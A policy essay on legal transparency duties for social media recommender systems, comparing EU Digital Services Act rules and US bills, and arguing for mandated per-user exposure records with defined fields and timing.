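# Laws to Make Recommender Systems Publicly Accountable, Including Records of What Each User Was Shown

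## What recommender systems choose, and why outsiders cannot see it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a platform shows to each user. The resulting stream of items is the user's feed. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all use recommender systems, as do music services, online shops and news aggregators. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) compares the software to a personal newspaper editor who decides what to print and what to hold back. The paper was written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body through which governments consult AI experts. According to figures it cites, more than half the world's people use social media, and internet users spend an average of over two and a half hours a day on it.

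Only the user sees what a recommender system chose for them, and usually only once, whereas anyone can buy a newspaper and check what its editor chose. Since about 2021, researchers and legislators in Europe and the United States have looked for a law that would let outsiders inspect these choices. One option is to require platforms to keep an exposure record, which is a dated list of the items shown to an account, whether or not the user reacted to them.

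### How a platform builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In the notes to a May update, X (2026) describes what happens each time a user asks for the feed.

The server first fetches its data on the user, such as recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two pools, one of recent posts from followed accounts and one of posts from everyone else. To search the second pool, a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts the user has already seen.

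A second model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of fifteen ways. These include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Friendly reactions carry positive weights and hostile ones negative weights. X's notes give the signs but not the values, so this example uses invented ones: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report. Suppose post A has a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report. It scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05. Post B, with chances of 8%, 0.2% and 0.01%, scores 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.09 and ranks first. If an engineer then doubles the weight on replies, A rises to 0.15 and B only to 0.11, so A ranks first, although neither the posts nor the user changed.

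The software next lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. The system then adds whatever the user does to the history that the server fetches next time.

Other platforms follow the same outline but predict different things. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook weighs likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube predicts how long a person will watch. Until 2012 YouTube predicted clicks, which led creators to use clickbait thumbnails. Companies choose these targets because they get an immediate signal each time they show someone a post, which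 they would not get for broader goals such as public satisfaction.

A recommender system that learns from users' reactions gets reactions only to items it chose itself, which is the problem that worried Knott and colleagues. Suppose a user likes cooking and politics equally, but her feed happens to give cooking seven places out of ten. She will click on more cooking. A system that merely counted clicks would treat this as a preference for cooking, give it eight places, and keep narrowing her feed. Knott and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Google DeepMind researchers that shows such an effect, though how much it happens to real people is disputed. An engineer at the company can correct the error in this example by dividing clicks by showings, but outsiders generally have, at best, only the clicks.

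### Why no public copy exists

Unlike a newspaper, a feed has no published edition that outsiders can look up later. The server assembles each feed on request from the posts available at that moment, based on one person's history, so two people will rarely see the same one. According to 2021 testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, just 100 items can be ordered in more than 10¹⁵⁶ ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

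Knowing whom a person follows does not help much either. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses this figure to show how much the ordering matters. Platforms have since moved further from showing people what the accounts they follow post, and towards feeds like TikTok's, where predictions mostly determine what a person sees.

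Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that companies hide nearly everything about their feeds except the final output. Each user sees only their own output. Leerssen (2023), in *Seeing What Others Are Seeing*, a doctoral thesis on EU transparency law, gives the example of "dark ads", which may sway an election without leaving a trace on the public record. He also describes Mark Zuckerberg's decision in January 2018 that Facebook's 2.1 billion users should see less news. Facebook said the change was good for people's well-being, but Leerssen notes that cutting the free reach of public pages might also have encouraged their owners to buy advertising. The announcement was public, but only Facebook's own data could show how much less news each person saw.

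Researchers have tried to work around this, with conflicting results. Ledwich and Zaitsev analyzed public YouTube recommendation data for 800 political and cultural channels and found that the recommendations led away from extreme channels. Ribeiro and colleagues sent robot users through YouTube and found that they could get from milder right-wing channels to more extreme ones. Knott and colleagues review both studies and explain that neither settles the matter, because the system is designed to treat people differently according to their histories. YouTube's public data described recommendations to an anonymous visitor with no history, and robots have very little. Researchers can also log the browsing of volunteers, who have real histories, but the people most drawn to extremism may be the least likely to volunteer.

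Companies can choose to record what their own recommender systems show each user. When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept a holdout group on the old chronological feed. For a period in 2020, its researchers logged every tweet that each user in their study saw. The study covered over 11 million accounts in the holdout group and over 46 million receiving recommendations. The researchers found that the recommender system amplified every category of political content they examined.

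### Posted, shown, reacted to, ranked

An impression is one showing of one item to one account. Arguments about social media often confuse impressions with other things. The difference is easier to see by following an invented post, which falsely claims that a vaccine causes infertility, into the feed of a user named Maria.

| | In Maria's case | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody posted | A public account publishes the claim at 9:00 | Anyone who looks |
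| What the platform showed | The claim appears third in her feed at 21:14 | Maria at that moment, and the platform |
| What she reacted to | She stops on it for eight seconds and scrolls on | The platform; the public sees only likes, comments and shares |
| Why it ranked there | The model predicted that she would linger | The platform, in part |

The number of harmful posts on a platform does not show how many people see them. Persily (2021), a Stanford law professor, made this point central to his testimony to a US Senate committee, *Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism*. He said there is a lot of harmful content online because there is a lot of every kind of content. What matters is who produces, sees and engages with it, and "no one outside the firms knows how often users are exposed". He cited one study of election disinformation on Twitter in 2016, which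 found that exposure was concentrated among about 1% of people and sharing among about 0.1%. Averages hide groups this small, which can still include millions of people on Facebook or YouTube.

Maria neither liked nor shared the claim, so public counts of reactions to it leave her out, though she may well remember the claim.

A record of what users were shown does not explain why the system ranked it that way, and publishing the code explains less than people expect. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, point out that a high weight on some type of content does not mean users see much of it, because exposure also depends on how much of it other people produce. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann called X's 2026 release less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions contained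 explicit preferences, he said, including one for posts by the company's owner, Elon Musk. In the new version a trained model selects posts, so any preference would be in the model's parameters rather than in a line of code that a reader can find.

Persily proposed that outsiders be able to measure what a recommender system delivers under different conditions, just as they can test a car's exhaust without the engine's blueprints. The comparison is good up to a point. Unlike a car's emissions, which are roughly the same whoever drives it, a feed has to be sampled user by user.

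### Who needs to know, and for what

Audiences want different things from recommender disclosures, and Leerssen argues that disclosure rules fail when their drafters have not decided what to make transparent, for whom and why.

Users mostly want to know why they were shown something. Stray and colleagues mention a man who was shown an ad asking whether he needed help coming out. A useful explanation would state what the platform had inferred about him and from which of his actions. A record of what he had been shown would also let him see any pattern the ad was part of.

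Researchers and journalists want to see patterns across many people and seldom need names. Stray and colleagues suggest that even trusted parties probably should not have data about individuals, and that figures for subgroups and regions would show where to look. But studying rare behaviour requires very large samples, and tracing change over time requires following the same anonymous account from month to month.

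A recommender system can harm people without their knowing it. If a platform never shows a woman a job advertisement, for example, she has no way of noticing. *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective*, by Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett, bases its proposal on this problem. It would give a third party ongoing access to the personalised content that a large, representative population receives, and to the information the platform has gathered about those people. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to compare what different people are shown. It also needs a way to test a company's claims about its software, such as the claim that it steers people towards mainstream news.

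If a family alleges in court that a platform fed their child dangerous material, the judge will want to know what that one account received, on which days and how often. Statistics about the general population will not show this, and screenshots will show it only for the moments when somebody took one.

### How the demand for exposure data arose

Outsiders could see more before 2018, because Facebook let developers and academics draw data through several channels. Then it emerged that a Cambridge University researcher had passed data on users and their connections to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook paid $5 billion under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission and closed some of those channels. Persily co-founded Social Science One, a project to give academics privacy-protected data by agreement with the companies. Its main Facebook dataset arrived after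 long delays and, according to Stray and colleagues, lacked data on roughly half of the platform's US users.

Two events hardened opinion in 2021. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser plug-in collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw, and kept them suspended even after the Commission wrote that the plug-in did not breach the settlement. Then Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal research. In October, Persily told the Senate that his own experience and the New York affair had convinced him that only federal legislation would work. He asked for researcher access and for public, privacy-protected tools that would show exposure as well as engagement. In December, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy asked policymakers to give platforms clear paths to "retain and share data", an early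 version of the idea that somebody must keep the data before it can be shared.

Not everyone put exposure first. Knott and colleagues thought the companies' own randomised experiments offered the best evidence, and proposed that outsiders help design some of them. In the same year, Stray and colleagues reported that researchers often asked for data on impressions as well as engagements. Leerssen's thesis then developed this request into a legal programme called "observability", which covers what circulates on a platform and who sees it as well as the algorithm. These positions are compatible, but they would produce different statutes.

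### What the law requires so far

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's general law on online intermediaries, from web hosts to social networks. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, which the authorities have designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator.

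The Act already counts a person as an "active recipient" of a platform if they are exposed to information on it, even if they click nothing. Its definition of a recommender system also includes search results, which computer scientists tend to treat separately. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), for example, reserves the term for personalised selection that can run without a query.

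Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is publicly accessible on the platform, which excludes other people's feeds. Vetted researchers can request more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 29, 2025, sets out the procedure. It lists "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" among the data they may request, so on paper they can ask for records of what each user was shown.

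But the same regulation allows a platform to reply that it has no such data. The European Commission anticipated this reply. The national regulator must check whether it is justified, and "the non-existence of the requested data" is one example of a valid reason. A platform can apparently refuse because it never kept the list, although commercial inconvenience does not automatically excuse a refusal. Courts and authorities face a similar limit when they use the Act to demand information about a particular user, because the order may cover only what the provider has already collected to run the service. That power is also meant for checking whether users have obeyed the law, not for examining the platform's own conduct.

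So EU law gives users a right of access to their exposure histories but does not require platforms to keep those histories for a set time. No law anywhere yet appears to require platforms both to keep complete exposure records and to release them. Outsiders cannot easily judge what platforms keep voluntarily. X's notes list a "served history" and "impression bloom filters" among the data the server fetches for each request. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that a program can use to check whether a user has probably already seen a post. This is enough to prevent repeats, but nobody can recover a dated list of posts from it.

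## Choosing what the law should require platforms to disclose

Legislators in Brussels, Washington and several US states have drafted very different duties for recommender systems, from a paragraph in the terms and conditions to a yearly outside audit. One way to compare these duties is to see which would produce an answer to a question that a parent, regulator or judge might ask, such as whether the feed steered 14-year-olds who watched dieting videos towards self-harm content.

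Regulators are already examining the cumulative effect of recommendations. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the concern that the system keeps recommending videos similar to those a user has already responded to, and that these can add up to harmful sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law* reports Amnesty International's finding that TikTok continued to expose vulnerable users to content that normalises self-harm after announcing safety measures.

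To answer the question, an investigator needs to know which accounts belong to 14-year-olds and what the platform showed them before and after the dieting videos. Some of the children may have searched for the material themselves, so the investigator also needs a comparison, such as similar teenagers on a different feed. Most of the options provide none of this information.

| Disclosure | Who gets it | What it would reveal about the 14-year-olds |
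|---|---|---|
| Ranking criteria in plain language | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions | Nothing specific to them |
| Inputs and grouped weights | The public | Which signals the system uses, but not what it showed them |
| Team performance metrics | The public | Whether the engineers had a reason to care |
| Holdout results | The public, as averages | Whether a redesign made things worse, if the figures separate out minors |
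| Non-profiled feed | Each user | Nothing, though it gives them a way out of the ordinary feed |
| Source code | Whoever the law names | How the system scores videos, but not which ones it picked |
| Company risk assessment | Regulators, then the public | Whatever the company looked for and chose to publish |
| Outside audit | Regulators, then the public | An answer, if the auditor tests what children's accounts receive |
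| Exposure records | Whoever the law names | What the feed showed them, day by day |

### Ranking criteria in plain language

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, not only the very large ones. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", the main parameters of its recommender system and any options users have for changing them. It must explain why it suggests certain items and give at least the most significant criteria. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples, and notes that platforms must also explain how much each parameter matters. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call the Act the first supranational regulation to deal with the transparency and controllability of recommender systems.

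A parent who read such a statement would learn that what her daughter watches affects what the feed shows her daughter next. That is true of nearly every user of nearly every feed, so the parent still would not know what the feed did to any particular child.

The Act does not define "plain and intelligible language" or "most significant", so platforms and their auditors have developed their own interpretations (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Checkbox*). Users also cannot check whether an explanation is true. Research cited in the same paper found that TikTok's app gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never left a comment.

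In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) looked for such explanations in the mobile apps of six large platforms. They collected 210 places where the interface explained a platform's decision or let the user act on it, and 114 of these concerned recommendations. Only 9% of the 114 appeared beside the recommended item, 7% linked to a history, log or repository where the user could check the explanation, and 2% offered a way to contest the decision. Guo and Wei treat these figures as a snapshot because interfaces change constantly. For advertising, 25% of cases came with checkable evidence, partly because platforms already run searchable repositories of advertisements, which the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. Users seem to get checkable evidence mainly where platforms are required to keep it.

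The *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (H.R. 6253), a 2025 bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a more useful disclosure. Platforms would have to tell minors which quantities the system is designed to optimise, such as time spent, and roughly how much each one counts. They would also have to show a notice when a minor first encounters a personalised feed, and update their terms after any material change. A parent would learn from this that the system is designed to keep her daughter watching, but not what it uses to do that.

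### Inputs, weights and source code

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects independent research with technology policy, wrote the *Better Feeds Model Bill* in 2025 as a template for US states that want platforms to disclose more concrete facts. Under the bill, a platform would publish a list of its recommender systems, a description of every input to each one, and the source of that data. It would also sort the weights in each system into four groups by importance, so the public would learn which signals matter most without seeing their exact weights.

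If platforms only have to publish ranking signals grouped by importance, they can make large changes to the ranking without disclosing them. For example, if replies are already in the top group, an engineer who doubles their weight can reorder millions of feeds without changing the published list.

None of the laws and bills compared here requires platforms to publish source code, and H.R. 6253 expressly protects trade secrets. A few companies have published theirs voluntarily. Reddit released its code in 2008 but eventually stopped updating the public copy, according to Stray and colleagues, who also warn that open code may help people manipulate a feed.

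Access to a platform's code would help answer some questions. An inspector could look for an explicit rule that demotes self-harm videos, or one that exempts certain accounts from that rule. But Stray and colleagues conclude that even the core ranking code explains little without detailed data on what users did, because a feed's output always depends on both several trained models and users' behaviour.

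Suppose a platform publishes all its code and weights. Its system ranks videos by the chance that a user will watch to the end, and a 14-year-old girl watches dieting videos to the end. In March, hardly anyone uploads self-harm videos that would hold her attention, so her feed contains none. In April, such videos become a trend among users her age, and the system shows her five a day. Someone who compared the code and weights from the two months would find no difference. To reproduce her April feed, they would need the trained models, her viewing history at each moment and the pool of videos available at the time. They could then rebuild her exposure record, but that would take far more work than having the platform keep it.

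### Team metrics and holdout groups

KGI's bill would also require platforms to disclose, each year, the objectives, key results and performance metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design recommender systems. These would show what a company rewards its engineers for, which matters because engineers can reach the same goal with many different weights. KGI expects publicity to push companies towards metrics that reflect what users value. If the published metric were minutes watched, the 14-year-old's parents would know that the team was not evaluated on what users spent those minutes watching. But a company could publish respectable objectives and evaluate its teams by other metrics in practice, and the bill does not require an outside audit of these disclosures, as it does for the holdout tests.

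The holdout tests are the most ambitious part of the bill. Whenever a platform changed its recommender system, it would have to keep at least one group of users on the old design for at least 12 months. Every year it would publish its measures of "long-term user value", averaged separately for the holdout group and for everyone else. The bill defines long-term user value as outcomes that match the deliberate, forward-looking preferences users have expressed, for example in surveys or settings. Clicks and viewing time do not count as evidence of it. An independent auditor would check the tests each year at the company's expense.

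This would be evidence of cause and effect, which no written description can provide. But the bill requires only averages, which can hide effects on the children in question. Suppose one user in a thousand is a 14-year-old who watches dieting videos, and a redesign raises the share of these children who say the app makes them feel worse from 20% to 40%. Across all users, the figure rises by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The bill does not require separate figures for minors, though the state attorney general could write rules that do.

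The comparison also measures only the effect of changes to the system, because KGI's holdout group keeps the old design. If the old design already pushed these teenagers towards self-harm videos, both groups would get them and the test would show no difference. Twitter's researchers could measure the effect of the whole recommender system because their holdout group had stayed on a chronological feed. To answer the question about 14-year-olds, a state would need to specify a holdout group like Twitter's.

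Withholding a change from people can also harm them, for example if the change is a new filter for self-harm content. KGI would therefore let the attorney general exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm, provided that they do not also increase engagement or revenue.

### A non-profiled feed

Legislators have been more eager to give users an alternative feed than to require platforms to disclose how the existing one works. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling. That option might be a chronological feed or one that ranks posts by general popularity.

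In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2021. *Kids Online Safety Act, Sec. 13 ("Filter Bubble Transparency")* (2023), a later version archived in AGORA, distinguishes an "opaque" algorithm, which uses personal data that the user did not supply for that purpose, from an "input-transparent" one, which does not. A platform with an opaque algorithm would have to tell users so and let them switch easily to an input-transparent version at no extra charge. That version could use data such as search terms, the accounts a person follows and their current location, but not their browsing history or inferences about them.

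H.R. 6253 uses most of this language but covers only minors who register an account. It makes the non-profiled feed their default, whereas the 2023 text covers all users and leaves them on the personalised feed until they switch. The House bill also drops the explicit permission to use the accounts a person follows, and instead allows data that express a "clear desire" to receive particular information. A following feed would probably qualify, but a careful drafter would state that in the bill.

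Under H.R. 6253, a 14-year-old would begin with a feed that ignored the dieting videos she had watched. That might protect her, but it would not reveal how the personalised feed affected other 14-year-olds, or stop self-harm videos from reaching her if they were generally popular. In *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*, the law professor Diab (2024) similarly objects that platforms can satisfy all such bills with a feed that uses no personal data and still amplifies inflammatory content. Diab would rather compel platforms to offer detailed controls or a choice of third-party algorithms.

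She would also have to give her real age. H.R. 6253 defines a covered user as a minor who opens an account, but sets no standard for how the platform should know a user's age. KGI's bill covers anyone the company knows, or should know, to be a minor. In practice, companies may rely on what users tell them. When Meta's auditors checked the EU ban on showing minors profiled advertising, they accepted users' stated age as "reasonable certainty", according to Solarova and colleagues. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would count as an adult and be missing from any figures about minors.

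Withrow and Weissmann (2025), writing for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, object in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that the 2021 bill would have forced many services to build a useless version of themselves. Their example is a hiking app that cannot suggest nearby trails. At least the 2023 version of the bill avoids that problem by letting the platform use the person's current location. Their objection is stronger for news sites and other services that rely on reading history.

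### Risk assessments and outside audits

Users reading terms and conditions can see only their own part of a platform. Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, distinguish this "horizontal" transparency from "vertical" transparency, which gives information to overseers who can examine effects across millions of people. They think the Digital Services Act's most novel transparency rules are vertical, though how much these achieve depends on the overseers.

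Its main instrument is the risk assessment. Under Article 34, a very large platform must identify and analyse each year the "systemic risks" that arise from its design and algorithms, including risks to minors and mental health. It must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An independent auditor then checks the platform's compliance, and the platform publishes the reports.

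In principle this could answer the question about the 14-year-olds, because the company holds all the data and the law requires it to investigate. TikTok's 2025 assessment lists exposure to "Concentrated Content" as a risk for younger users, meaning material that "may be fine when viewed occasionally, but may be problematic if viewed repeatedly". The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, quotes that passage in its second yearly survey of the assessments.

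Naming a risk takes much less work than measuring it. In February 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and its personalised feed could harm users, including minors. That finding and the later one in November, about rabbit holes, are preliminary, and TikTok may yet rebut them. If the Commission is right, TikTok recorded the risk but did not properly measure how much its feed was causing it.

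The Board says its survey of 25 designated services deals with risks and does not give an overview of harm that has actually happened. It does not call any company's countermeasure a good or best practice. It notes that many companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy, and that the screen-time tools a company offers do not necessarily work. Some civil society groups asked for more concrete information, including the results of the experiments companies run when they change a recommender system.

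*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the reports available by December 1, when the 2026 round was still incomplete. Their main subject was child safety. Most companies now measure their procedures against guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission issued in July 2025. Meta reported that it had "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat added new risks, such as criminals recruiting children. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

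Some of the numbers platforms report do not help much either. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. A count of removed self-harm videos would also be incomplete, since it would leave out the videos TikTok missed and how often it showed them to children.

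Because companies assess themselves, much depends on their auditors. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. An auditor can find out whether a website checks ages by visiting it, but it is much harder to see what a personalised feed does to a particular group of children.

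Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors handled that harder task by comparing four public reports from the first round of audits, from late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. To test whether users could really change their recommendations, EY reported inspecting YouTube's output before and after changing the settings, but it gave no measure of the difference. For Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed in nearly identical words that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG conceded that it could not obtain enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made during the year. In the public reports, the platforms with vaguer audits passed, while TikTok, whose auditor admitted the limits of its tests, received negative conclusions. The confidential annexes may describe better tests.

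KPMG also gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating it. The audit therefore lacked the finding parents would most want.

Part of the difficulty is that the auditors worked to a standard derived from financial auditing, which checks whether a company's controls exist and work at a given moment. A recommender system may behave differently the following week. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users and record what the feed shows them. For example, an auditor could set up accounts as 14-year-olds, watch dieting videos and count what the feed recommends next. Massachusetts legislators could write such a test into S. 51, a bill that would require third-party audits of how online services target and deliver content to minors. Because artificial accounts have short, invented histories, the test could show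 that a feed can steer a child but couldn't measure how often it steers real children.

Court cases have also given outsiders access to platforms' internal documents. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with evidence from US lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents. Platforms have to do this only after somebody sues, whereas they produce risk assessments every year.

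### Exposure records

Only exposure records contain the facts that the question is about, though EU law does not yet make platforms keep them.

If platforms kept records of what each user was shown, an investigator could compare 10,000 accounts belonging to 14-year-olds who watched several dieting videos in the first week of March with 10,000 similar accounts that watched none. Suppose self-harm videos made up 2 in every 1,000 impressions for both groups in February, and by the end of March the figure was 12 in 1,000 for the first group and still 2 for the second. The investigator would then exclude the teenagers who had searched for self-harm videos or followed accounts that post them. If most of the gap remained, the platform would need to explain it.

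This would not quite settle whether the feed *steered* them. Teenagers who watch dieting videos may already be more unhappy, and may linger on self-harm videos whenever one appears. The feed would then be responding to their existing unhappiness as well as pushing them along. To separate these effects, the investigator would need similar teenagers whom the platform had randomly assigned to a different feed, and records of what both groups were shown. Holdout groups and exposure records are therefore much more useful together, and a legislature that can require only one should know that investigators would then struggle to separate these effects.

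Exposure records also cannot explain why an item ranked where it did, which inputs and weights can help explain. And a list of everything a 14-year-old has seen about dieting and self-harm is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. Ranking criteria, weights and team metrics do not raise this privacy problem, which may be one reason legislators have turned to them first.

### Whether to require disclosure at all

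KGI argues for mandates in the opening findings of its bill. Companies earn more from advertising when people spend more time on their platforms, so many of them optimise for engagement instead of user satisfaction. KGI links this to overuse, depression, anxiety and polarisation, especially among children. It adds that independent experts cannot tell consumers which services are worth using without knowing what each feed is optimised for. The bill would let users enforce its requirements by suing for at least $5,000 per violation.

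Withrow and Weissmann doubt the premise that recommendation algorithms drive polarisation. They cite an experiment in which users who moved from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one became more likely to click on partisan news, and another in which people who left social media before the 2020 US election did not become much less polarised. They also worry that officials will use audit findings to justify regulating speech, and that platforms will respond by hosting less of it. They think the Massachusetts bill makes this threat explicit. They also think competition already disciplines platforms, since users who disliked Twitter's new policies left for Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads, and Bluesky lets people choose software that filters posts to their own taste.

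Competition works less well when customers cannot see what they are getting. Users noticed when Twitter changed its content policies because the decisions and their results were public. But if self-harm videos gradually became more common in the feeds of one group of 14-year-olds, neither they nor anyone else outside the company would be able to see the change.

The studies that Withrow and Weissmann cite are also about politics, and the evidence on young people's mental health is less settled. Söderlund and colleagues report a general correlation between social media use and poor mental health among adolescents, but the findings are inconsistent and their meaning is disputed. R Street treats this kind of uncertainty as a reason for lawmakers to be humble and hold off, while Söderlund and colleagues treat it as a reason to get data to overseers and researchers. The second view seems better,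 at least on disclosure, since the uncertainty comes from outsiders' lack of data, which waiting will not fix. The two experiments came from a partnership with academics on the 2020 election that Facebook was free to refuse.

The two sides disagree more about the principle than about the details. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is a US bill that would give independent experts controlled access to platforms' data. Withrow and Weissmann call it perhaps the most thoughtful federal proposal of its kind. They want it to protect users' privacy, exclude some proprietary data, and settle in advance who is liable if researchers mishandle the data.

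## Defining the record of what each account was shown

If a law only required platforms to "keep records of recommended content," a platform could comply by saving a list of whatever its servers generated, without times, and deleting it after a week. An investigator could learn almost nothing from that list about the 14-year-olds who watched dieting videos. Legislators therefore have to define several details that a reluctant company could otherwise exploit.

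### Which companies to cover

The Digital Services Act offers a ready-made definition of an online platform as a service that stores information its users provide and also spreads it to the public (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *The EU Digital Services Act*). This covers social media and online marketplaces but not cloud storage or web hosting. Most platform duties do not apply to firms with fewer than 50 employees and low turnover. The heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms, those whose users number at least about a tenth of the EU's population.

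A high user threshold imposes the cost only on companies that can easily afford it, but misses smaller apps that are popular with teenagers. A US state would need a lower number, since a tenth of Massachusetts's population is only about 700,000 people. A company could stay under the threshold by splitting one service into two. Drafters can prevent this by counting together the users of all services that share an account system or a recommender system.

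The phrase "information its users provide" probably excludes services that recommend from their own catalogue, such as a film streaming service. That seems a reasonable limit, at least at first, because nobody reviews most user uploads before the software recommends them.

Advertising networks, which fill ad slots on other firms' sites and apps, are harder to classify. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think they count as platforms but find the Act unclear on who their "recipients" are. If a statute leaves this open, a platform could let an affiliated network fill part of its feed and then argue that it did not choose those items. The duty to keep records should fall on whoever runs the feed and cover everything in it.

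### What counts as "shown"

Apps usually download more items than a person looks at, so that the next one appears without a delay. Suppose a server sends a 14-year-old girl 30 videos, 3 of them about self-harm. She scrolls through 8, 2 of them about self-harm, and stays for at least two seconds on 5, 1 of them about self-harm. Self-harm videos make up 10% of what the platform sent, 25% of what reached her screen and 20% of what she stayed on. A company could defend any of these figures as the share she was shown.

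The easiest event to record is the sending of a post, because the server does it and the record doesn't depend on the user's phone. Platforms already distinguish sending from seeing. X's published code notes, for example, list one filter for posts the user has seen and another for posts the server has already served in that session. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the feed through roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025 and found code that can send the identifiers of served posts to an internal data stream. Other code can log, under each viewer's user ID, how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts X served. This political count is off by default, and X has not published its live settings, so the code shows only that X can keep the count.

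A record only of what was sent overstates what people saw. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of logs from a mobile news app. The logs listed the articles the app generated for each user but didn't confirm that any of them reached a screen, so Park could treat them only as evidence of what was available. A platform could also pad such a record. If it sent the girl 270 harmless videos that her app never displayed, the self-harm share of her record would fall from 10% to 1%.

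Recording what was on screen comes closer to what most people mean by "shown". Advertisers already insist on this measurement. The Media Rating Council, a US industry body, counts a display ad as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. Platforms that can measure this for ads can also measure it for ordinary posts. But the measurement depends on an app that the company writes and that may lose its connection.

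A minimum viewing time would remove items that people scroll past from the record. Designers could also keep items out of the record by making them shorter than the minimum, such as a 1.9-second preview under a two-second rule. In the example, the rule would drop a self-harm video that the girl saw and hurried away from, though a psychologist might find it more interesting than the one she watched.

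The law can avoid setting a minimum time on screen by defining "shown" as sent for display and requiring a separate field for the number of seconds that at least half of the item was on screen. Investigators can then apply whatever minimum suits their question. Padding would appear as a run of rows with zero seconds, and a jump in the share of such rows from one month to the next would give the regulator a reason to investigate.

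### Which fields to keep

The exposure record needs one row for each impression. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Field | Bytes | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the account or device | 8 | Which showings belong to the same person |
| Item and version | 12 | What the person saw, if somebody later edited it |
| Time sent and seconds on screen | 12 | Whether the self-harm videos came before or after the dieting videos |
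| Position | 2 | Whether the item came first or fortieth |
| Surface and type of device | 3 | Whether it appeared in the feed, a notification or search results |
| How playback started | 1 | Whether the user chose to play it |
| Payer and type of payment | 9 | Whether money helped it get there |
| Account that reshared it | 8 | How it reached this person |
| Source of the candidate | 2 | Whether it came from a followed account or from everyone else |
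| Three largest influences on its score | 6 | What the system expected the user to do |
| System version, experiment group and feed setting | 9 | Which recommender system produced the result |

These add up to 72 bytes, so 100 bytes a row leaves some room for indexes.

The record needs exact times. Park's logs did not preserve the order of events within a day, so when a user clicked an article that was also on that day's list, Park could not tell whether the click or the list came first. An investigator asking whether the feed led the girl from dieting to self-harm would have the same problem if the record had only dates.

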